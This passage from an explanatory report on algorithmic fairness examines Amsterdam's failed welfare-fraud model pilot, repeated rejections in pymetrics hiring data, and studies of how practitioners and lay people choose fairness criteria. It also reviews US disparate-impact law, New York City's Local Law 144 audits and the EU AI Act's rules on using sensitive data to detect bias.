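Even if the city had equalized the shares by reducing the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants in the same position (34% compared with 26%). Such applicants make up a smaller part of the non-Dutch group, so the same share of the whole group is a larger share of them.

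### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, a form of pre-processing.

Suppose the data contain 100 applicants from each group, and the labels mark 60 of the non-Western and 45 of the Western applicants as worth investigating. The usual formula gives each of the 60 a weight of 0.875 and each of the 45 a weight of about 1.17, so that each set counts as 52.5 people. It adjusts the remaining applicants in the opposite direction, so that they count as 47.5 in each group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the training data. This does not guarantee an equal false-positive share, so the city still had to measure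 the result.

On the earlier applications, the correction worked. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false-positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications. The direction of the errors then changed:

| | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
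| Original model, earlier applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Men (nationality gap nearly gone) |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more applications than the city had intended, and Lighthouse Reports found it barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

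More than half of the training examples were labeled "investigation worthy," but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so a cutoff suited to the training data was likely to flag too many applicants. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of investigations. The difference in rates explains part of the failure, but Lighthouse Reports found no similarly clear explanation for the reversal between groups.

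Some of the reversal may be due to chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, z would be about 1.4, which is not significant. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, z would be about 2.1, which is significant. The city was more cautious than the journalists and, according to openresearch.amsterdam, could not determine from its final evaluation whether the model discriminated. It also found fewer false positives than under the old method, which conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account.

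The journalists' figures have limits too. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the requested calculations and returned the totals. The staff could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. In both accounts, however, the pilot failed to confirm the fairness found in the earlier test. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than caseworkers do.

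Correcting one gap widened others. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality increased that difference, which the city had not tested for. The share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls this kind of tradeoff mathematically guaranteed. The theorems rule out satisfying all the criteria together, but a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once.

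### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks compare one model with another, but an organization also has to compare the model with the process it would replace. Amsterdam was unusual in measuring its caseworkers' errors, and when it stopped the pilot, it returned to a process that it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Pulitzer Center quotes Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calling this "a decision to go back to the analog process." Stopping the model therefore did not remove the bias, although this does not show that the model was better than the caseworkers.

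Researchers can also use field records to follow a person from one decision to the next. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions were rejected for all of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the overall average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Employers sometimes shared a model, so a second application could produce exactly the same score. Auditors could audit each model separately for bias, find every impact ratio acceptable and still miss this pattern.

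The cause of the repeated rejections at pymetrics is harder to establish. The researchers compared them with an experiment in which others had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had made those résumés equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that several employers may reasonably care about. Those differences could explain some of the repeated rejections.

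A simulation gives some reason to doubt that the rejected applicants were unsuitable for every position. The researchers had 495 models score 939 applicants, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. Applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions related to their earlier choices to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

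Researchers cannot tell which rejections were mistakes without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. In Smith's interview, Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. This would take up some interview slots, but it would provide the labels for rejected people that ordinary hiring records lack.

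## Who chooses the criterion: practitioners, the public and the law

Amsterdam's officials chose which errors their welfare model should spread evenly across groups, and a different criterion would have shown the opposite bias. In many organizations, whoever builds the model makes this choice. The law limits what developers can do, and the people the model scores rarely have a say.

### Developers with a new toolkit

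Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time. All 11 had already dealt with fairness problems at work. They trained a model in advance to predict who needed extra tutoring, using records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. They then spent an hour trying out both toolkits and applying one of them while thinking aloud. The researchers also ran a survey, in which 56 practitioners completed at least one section and 21 completed everything.

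Most participants assumed from the start that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, and none considered that other features might be proxies for them. Hardt and colleagues had rejected this approach six years earlier.

The toolkits also affected what participants tried to predict. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to a category because the toolkits supported that better. Sorting students into "needs tutoring" and "doesn't" requires a cutoff, and every gap the toolkit then reports depends on where that cutoff is set.

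Most participants wrote code by copying examples from the tutorials. Only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean. Copying an example also copies its fairness criterion, so a developer could level down, as Fairlearn's introductory example did, without deciding to.

Participants wanted clearer explanations of when to use each metric, charts they could show to managers, and advice from legal and education experts. The survey suggests that better software would solve only part of the problem. Only five of 31 respondents said their organization had a defined process for handling fairness, and 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution.

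An hour with unfamiliar software is a hard test, and people may do better on data they know. But these participants had more experience with fairness problems than many developers do.

### What people choose for themselves

Two studies asked people without AI training to choose the criteria for a credit-rating model trained on the German Credit data. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 people software that explained eight criteria and asked each person to rank three. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) recruited 30 people for sessions of nearly two hours. Participants first chose which of the model's 20 features to check for unfairness, then picked or invented a criterion for each chosen feature and set the largest amount of unfairness they would accept.

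Three of the criteria are new here:

- Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who match on a relevant feature, such as savings or employment.
- Counterfactual fairness, as these studies measured it, requires a person's result to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. This is the substitution test described earlier.
- Consistency requires similar people to get the same result.

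| | First choices, 2025 study | Criteria paired with features, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 18 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 31 |
| Consistency | 5 | 18 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 20 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 10 |
| Participant's own criterion | not offered | 28 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

The first column adds up to 20 because two people ranked two criteria equally. The second omits three pairings with other criteria.

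Nobody in the later study chose demographic parity, and in the earlier one two people ranked it third, despite its popularity among researchers. This may be partly because the data labeled each applicant as a good or bad credit risk, and participants could see those labels. Neither study tested a case with unreliable labels, where the argument for demographic parity is stronger.

In the 2026 study, 20 of the 26 participants whose answers the researchers analyzed used between two and four criteria. One person, for example, chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign-worker status and conditional statistical parity for gender. Participants also considered attributes that are not legally protected. They selected six features on average, and 15 wanted to check whether the model treated applicants without a registered telephone unfairly.

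In the 2025 study, the largest group gap that participants would accept averaged about nine percentage points. Luo and colleagues call this stricter than the law, but the four-fifths rule limits the ratio of selection rates, so whether it is stricter depends on the rates themselves. A nine-point gap passes the rule when the rates are 90% and 81%, a ratio of 0.90, but fails when they are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70.

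All but one of the participants in the 2025 study then met in three teams to agree on a criterion. The researchers had deliberately mixed people with different preferences in each team. The first team voted by majority. The second insisted on unanimity and reached a deadlock before compromising, and a few members dominated the third team's debate. All three teams combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, and one added consistency. Two teams put the group criterion first, and the other put the individual one first. None had to decide how much accuracy to give up, or what to do if a real model could not satisfy the whole combination.

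One participant noticed a weakness in counterfactual fairness. Changing an applicant's age or sex in the data had little effect on the model's predictions, although results clearly differed between age groups. Barach's audit found the same pattern in criminal-justice records.

Both samples were small and most participants were young, so the counts are weak evidence of public opinion. The 2026 analysis also left out four people who thought a fair model should use the right information about ability to repay, and discarded some answers from three others who wanted certain features removed. Still, the studies show that people without technical training can give reasons for their choices, and that a single criterion applied to every attribute would satisfy few of them.

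### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

US employment law starts from selection rates but does not stop there. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps that courts generally follow in a disparate-impact case:

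1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice produces different outcomes for a protected group, usually with a statistic such as the impact ratio.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need without undue hardship for the employer.

If the employer succeeds at step 2 and the plaintiff fails at step 3, the plaintiff loses. Because an employer can justify a gap, the test is closer to the conditional parity that many lay participants chose than the four-fifths calculation alone suggests.

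Courts seldom apply disparate treatment to automated decisions because it requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a model. However, Cen and colleagues note that some people think it should apply to any algorithm that takes a protected attribute as an input.

Setting a separate cutoff for each group is especially risky in employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A US employer therefore has a strong legal reason to avoid this method, even though it did best in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark. Methods that use the attribute only during training are easier to defend, but using it there may still be unlawful, and the model may still learn hidden cutoffs.

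In April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September, the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The Justice Department's later opinion against the 1978 guidelines, described in the first section, goes further. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but without the agency's help they have to gather the evidence themselves. Employers may now see correcting a racial gap as riskier than leaving it, because the ban on disparate treatment still applies.

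### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

Step 3 is hard for an applicant who wants to challenge a large model. Training a comparable model takes computing power, expertise and data that few plaintiffs have. Employers and vendors can also refuse to share the original model or its training data by claiming they are trade secrets. Earlier methods that map the full range of possible models work well when every input is one of a few categories, but not for text or video interviews.

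Cen and colleagues propose showing that a better model exists without building it. Suppose an employer's model has an error rate of 20% and a selection gap of 15 points. If the Pareto frontier includes a model with the same error rate and a gap of five points, the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative.

Finding the frontier, the lowest prediction loss achievable at each size of gap, usually means training many large models. The researchers instead derive a formula for an upper bound on that loss. A plaintiff could train as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, fit the formula to the results, and estimate the bound for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model has a higher loss than the bound at the same gap, a better model should exist. If its loss is lower, the result is inconclusive, because the true frontier may be lower still.

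The method has been tested only on artificial data. It measures performance by prediction loss and discrimination by demographic parity, while a court might care more about how well the people hired do their jobs. The employer would also have to supply a sample of the training data and estimates of the size of the model and its full training set. This would disclose less than handing over the model, but the employer could still object.

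An alternative must also be lawful, which rules out separate cutoffs by race or sex. A plaintiff could instead propose different inputs or a better label. A better label made a large difference to the health algorithm in the previous section. A plaintiff could also propose training the same model several times and keeping the version with the smallest gap, provided the gap stays small on new applicants.

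### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure bias in automated hiring and promotion tools even if no one has sued. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use these tools must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates that a tool is being used. Violations carry civil penalties.

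The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects people to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can expose gaps like the one Wilson and Caliskan found for Black men. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone assessed, then divides it by the highest group's share.

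The median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who include 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The published ratio would be 1.0, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.5.

Under certain conditions, employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Pooling can hide gaps in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. The audit does not measure error rates. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, though not necessarily with other discrimination laws.

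DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

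Part of the difficulty comes from the law itself. According to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law or may not use a tool the law covers, and an outsider cannot tell which. A low number of published audits would therefore be poor evidence of whether employers comply.

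### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the European Union, a developer may need special permission even to measure a gap between groups. Data-protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. According to the annotated text of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer comparing men with women has to follow only the ordinary data-protection rules.

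The original AI Act of 2024 included an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, process sensitive data if it was strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Providers are the organizations that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, put this exception in a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organizations that use a system, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool.

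The exception comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
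- Its records explain why it needed the data.

In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and have a clearly limited scope, National Law Review reports. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard for everyone.

Two of the conditions could make good auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from checking individual records. The deletion rule is a problem in cases like Amsterdam's, where the correction failed only in the live pilot, because an organization that had deleted its data after the first test would have to collect more to discover the failure. The exception also probably does not cover group-specific cutoffs, which require the attribute for every new decision and not just until the bias is corrected.

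The amendments expanded the permission to look for bias but postponed the duty to do so. Under the original timetable, providers of high-risk systems would have had to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a also states that the extended permission creates no obligation to test. As of December 2026, an employer may process data on race to check a hiring tool under the conditions above, but the AI Act does not require it to.

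A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies therefore have a reason to release a product early and then leave its design alone, although correcting bias usually requires changing it. Existing bans on discrimination still apply in the meantime.

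### Measuring a gap without the data

Checking a model for a racial gap requires data on people's race, which a firm may lack or be unable to use in decisions. US credit rules, for instance, generally bar lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgage lending. Some employers did not let the vendor pymetrics ask about race, and Bommasani and colleagues found that gender was also missing for 52% of applicants. If an employer does not ask for this information, neither the employer nor an applicant who wants to sue can calculate the employer's impact ratio.

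The workarounds described earlier are imperfect, since guessing race from names can hide a gap and a separate test group may not resemble the real applicants.

Where the law permits, it is better to ask applicants directly, make the answer voluntary and store it separately from their applications. An auditor can then link the answers to the model's decisions without giving them to the model or the hiring managers. Some people will decline, so the auditor should report how many did and whether the model selected them at a different rate.
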